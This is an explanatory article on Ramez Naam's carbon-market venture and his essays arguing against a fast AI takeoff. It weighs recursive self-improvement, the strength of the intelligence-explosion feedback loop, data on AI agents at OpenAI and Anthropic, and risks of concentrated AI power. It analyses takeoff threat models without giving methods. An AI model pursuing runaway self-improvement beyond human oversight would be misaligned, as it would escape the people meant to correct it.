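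In September 2018 Naam announced that he had joined Nori, a Seattle start-up that ran an online marketplace for carbon credits. Farmers who changed their methods so that their soil held more carbon could sell credits to companies that wanted to offset their emissions. Nori recorded the sales on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter. Nori raised $17.25 million from investors and in 2023 signed a $14.4 million agreement with Bayer covering 400,000 acres of farmland.

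Nori closed in 2024 after seven years. According to GeekWire, its chief executive, Matt Trudeau, blamed a shortage of funding and a stagnant voluntary credit market. AgNavigator's *Beware shiny object syndrome… What went wrong for carbon marketplace Nori?* (2024) attributed the failure to uncertainty over how to measure and credit the carbon removed. The two explanations fit together, since companies have little reason to buy credits they cannot trust. A blockchain can prove who owns a credit but not how much carbon is in a field. Nori also depended on voluntary buyers, whereas the carbon tax in *The Infinite Resource* would have been compulsory.

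Naam later became chief futurist and a partner at Prime Movers Lab, a venture capital firm, according to an undated XPRIZE biography. On his website, Naam says he is launching his own venture firm, focused mainly on climate and clean energy. He does not name the firm or give a date, but it is probably PlanetaryVC. The website does not include the amount the firm has raised or the companies it has backed.

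## Arguments against a fast AI takeoff

Naam thinks AI research, like solar manufacturing, has diminishing returns, so progress continues but each step takes more resources than the last. He has argued since 2014 that this will stop machines from rapidly improving themselves beyond human understanding.

Naam argues against a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within a year, months or days. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes Good's 1965 definition of an "ultraintelligent machine", now usually called superintelligence, as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

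Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some writers use the term for any feedback from better AI to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without human help. Naam uses the broad sense and accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but he doubts that even a fully autonomous loop would produce a fast takeoff.

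### The 2014 essays

Naam first argued against a fast AI takeoff in two guest posts for the blog of the novelist Charlie Stross. Because he wrote about uploaded minds and taught at Singularity University, people assumed he expected a singularity in his lifetime. *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* explained why he did not. It was a response to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author who had predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and then build better and better successors at an accelerating pace.

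Naam objected that interesting problems become disproportionately harder as they grow. His example was computational chemistry, the field Apex NanoTechnologies had worked in. A dollar bought trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, yet chemists still could not solve the exact equations for molecules with more than a few electrons. Even with the fastest approximate methods, doubling the size of a problem quadrupled the work. Naam supposed, by analogy, that designing intelligence works the same way.

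Suppose a team builds an AI twice as capable as the whole team. The AI can put twice as much design effort into its successor. If the effort required grows with the square of intelligence, doubling the effort multiplies intelligence by the square root of two, about 1.41, so the successor is 41% more intelligent than the first AI. The successor is only 1.41 times as good a designer as the first AI, so the next version improves by a factor of the square root of 1.41, or 19%. The next two gains are 9% and 4%. Together, all the gains after the first AI only double its intelligence, to four times the team's.

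Naam originally mistakenly divided by 1.41 instead of multiplying, and concluded that the AI could build only a successor "70% as intelligent as itself". He corrected the essay after readers objected that an AI cleverer than its makers should at least be able to match their work. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes the uncorrected version in the critique *Complexity no Bar to AI* and points out that the AI could copy itself. The correction answers that objection but weakens Naam's conclusion, since the AI now becomes much more intelligent before the loop runs out.

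In the sequel, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, Naam presented a spreadsheet in which a reader, Paul Baumbart, had tried several levels of difficulty. Intelligence levelled off in almost every case where difficulty grew faster than intelligence. If difficulty grows as the kth power of intelligence, the ceiling is 2^(k/(k−1)) times the intelligence of the original team. That gives about 2.8 for a cube and 4 for a square, but 2,048 for a power of 1.1. Intelligence could therefore level off far above that of the original team, and Naam had no measurement of the true power.

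The ceiling also depends on every generation having the same computing power. Gwern argues that a capable AI could obtain more computers, as people and companies do, and that an AI that levelled off well above human ability would still transform the world. An AI could also get around a hard problem. Naam had listed protein folding among the problems that were still difficult, and Gwern points to AlphaFold 2, a later AI program that predicts protein shapes without solving the exact physics.

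Another assumption is that each AI designs its successor from scratch. If it could build on earlier work, going from intelligence 1 to 2 would take three units of effort (2² − 1²), from 2 to 3 would take five, and from 3 to 4 would take seven. An AI that supplied effort in proportion to its intelligence would need 3 years for the first step, 2.5 for the second and 2.3 for the third, approaching two years per step. Intelligence would keep growing without limit, but at a nearly steady rate rather than explosively.

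*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from the research group Forethought, supports Naam against Vinge. It shows that growth can shoot towards infinity only if the time needed for each cycle of the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. But growth can be faster than exponential without shooting towards infinity, so a fast takeoff remains possible even if Vinge was wrong.

Hertling (2014), another novelist, wrote a friendly rebuttal titled *The singularity is still closer than it appears*. He compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which means combining several probabilities that nobody knows well. The same uncertainty affects people who expect an intelligence explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that their case rests on assumptions about growth that lack enough support.

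Naam's real-world example was Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of its own processors to design better ones. Even so, the time it took for processor performance to double stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that a feedback loop need not explode. It is weaker evidence about AI that does research, because better processors did not make Intel's engineers cleverer.

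He was also wrong about incentives. He thought very little work on strong AI was happening because companies had no reason to want a machine with its own opinions, but by 2026 OpenAI was aiming to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Naam was writing mainly about sentient machines, though, and he foresaw strong demand for a non-sentient AI secretary that could carry out complex instructions.

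### The five-to-ten-times threshold

Noah Smith persuaded Naam to return to the subject after a long private debate. In September, Smith published Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), which used data from AI companies instead of the chemistry analogy. Naam concluded that the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself.

The estimate uses a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists. According to Paradigm's *RSI Simulator*, an online game based on the paper, they are a recently formed group called the Elasticity Institute. The economists break the loop into separate effects, such as how much improvements in AI speed up the discovery of better algorithms, and use these to work out the loop's overall strength.

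In a simplified example of the threshold, better AI makes research 10% faster, and the faster research produces still better AI, which speeds up research again. If the second boost is also 10%, the acceleration sustains itself, and if each boost is larger than the last, it runs away. Naam estimates that the loop has a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself. At a fifth, the second boost would be 2% and the third 0.4%, and all the boosts together would make research about 12.5% faster. Progress would continue at that higher speed but accelerate further only with a push from something else, such as more computing power.

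Two of the economists, who work at METR, draw a more cautious conclusion from the same model. In their note for METR, they call their estimates "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much improvements in AI speed up algorithmic progress. The strength of the whole loop depends on this, so Naam's margin of five to ten, which he himself calls tentative, is less secure than it sounds.

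### What agents did for OpenAI's researchers

Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. In his October essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the comparison Naam finds most telling is that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

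A 124-fold increase is about seven doublings, so each doubling of tokens came with only about 7% more experiments. Even that may overstate the agents' contribution, because OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly and would have allowed more experiments anyway.

However, the figure of 124 overstates how much work went in. The typical OpenAI researcher used agents modestly at the start of 2026, so any regular use was bound to look like an enormous increase. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. If an agent's day counts the same as a person's, total labour was about four times what the humans supplied alone. Diminishing returns are much milder if four times the labour produced 1.6 times the experiments. The number of experiments is also a poor measure of progress, since one good experiment can be worth more than a hundred bad ones.

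Naam also argued that the agents needed help on much shorter tasks than coding benchmarks had led people to expect. Over six months, OpenAI found that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company still concluded that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", though it did not expect the overall pace to rise as fast as the amount of code or the number of experiments.

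Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues that automating tasks does not necessarily speed up the work as a whole. He writes that many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code but release products only moderately faster. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will soon be able to do that work too. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

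*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes Patel's main comparison, which is with mathematics. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research has the features that made this possible: the results can be checked, and AI can practise thousands of times.

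This is a strong reply to arguments based on what agents cannot do today, especially since their success rates at OpenAI generally rose between January and July. It is less convincing about cost, because testing an idea for a large model may require an expensive training run, while checking a proof takes little computing power. Naam's case also does not depend on agents continuing to need people, since he says diminishing returns would persist even if AI did all the research and coding.

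### Whether progress is speeding up

Naam argues that AI companies need exponentially more resources just to maintain their pace. He cites Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining that pace, which would mean that much of AI's help offsets the growing difficulty of the research.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion in November. According to Smith, they found that each unit of progress had cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But they also found that progress had accelerated, whereas Naam wrote in a September heading, "We're Not Seeing Signs of Acceleration".

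METR disagreed with that heading too. It spent three months inside Anthropic and reported in November that the company's models had improved as much in a year as they previously would have in two. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot fully check this. Smith notes that METR used Anthropic's internal measure of capability and data that are not public. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the evidence METR had found most useful, shortly before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said the evidence might help competitors, which is plausible, but it also had an interest in appearing to be ahead.

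The acceleration METR described was already under way in late 2025. If METR is right, Naam was wrong in September to say there were no signs of acceleration, although he could not have seen Anthropic's internal data. His larger claim could still be true, because doubling the speed of research is one large boost, and the loop sustains itself only if that boost leads to another at least as large.

### More agents, faster answers

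A company with enough computers can run a million copies of an AI researcher, and some forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on how much those copies would add. In his October essay, Naam compared those forecasts' assumptions with experiments in which many agents worked on the same problems. He found that adding agents could solve many problems faster but helped much less with harder ones, where the gains shrank quickly and might stop altogether. If no single agent is able to solve a problem, a group of them may not be able to either.

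Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that adding agents and computing power to a problem will bring more waste and repetition. Naam has less evidence for very large groups of agents. He extended the experimental curves to a billion agents and admitted that he had less data than he would like.

The Navier–Stokes solution is a possible counterexample, since Smith notes that many people attribute it to a large swarm of agents. It would clearly contradict Naam's argument only if a single agent could not have solved the problem with more time.

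Speed may also matter more than Naam allows. If a million agents could do ten years of ordinary AI research in one year, AI would improve very quickly, even if no group of agents could solve a harder problem than a single agent could. Naam responds that a self-sustaining loop might require conceptual breakthroughs, and he leaves open whether groups of agents can produce them.

Smith, who published both essays, is agnostic about an explosion and doubts that the answer matters much in practice. He expects steady progress alone to make the AI of 2040 "look godlike". Naam also expects AI to advance incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. But the speed still matters for AI safety, because a government that can respond to a change over ten years may be helpless if it happens in three months.

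Naam wrote in September, "I could be wrong," adding that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could well be doing the same. A breakthrough in how well agents divide up hard problems would undermine his October argument, and better measurements could change his estimate of the loop's strength. He also made predictions about newly released Anthropic data, which he treats as a natural experiment that could change his mind.

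### Many AIs or one

If takeoff is slow, a company with a small lead cannot turn it into permanent control within months, and its rivals have time to catch up. This fits the future Naam wants. In April 2026 he predicted that AI would be "democratized, commoditized, and not monopolized". In July he contrasted a single perfect AI with "a messy plural world of competing AIs", and in November he posted an interview about the risks of concentrated power under the title *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*. Kaden Lane, a character in Naam's novel *Nexus*, has a similar fear.

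Naam's own argument about costs is a reason to doubt that this future will arrive on its own. If each advance takes exponentially more money and computing power, fewer companies will be able to afford the next one. Cheaper rivals might stay close behind, but a few very rich companies would still decide what the most capable systems could do. Competition also does little to prevent misuse, the problem Lane faces in *Crux*.
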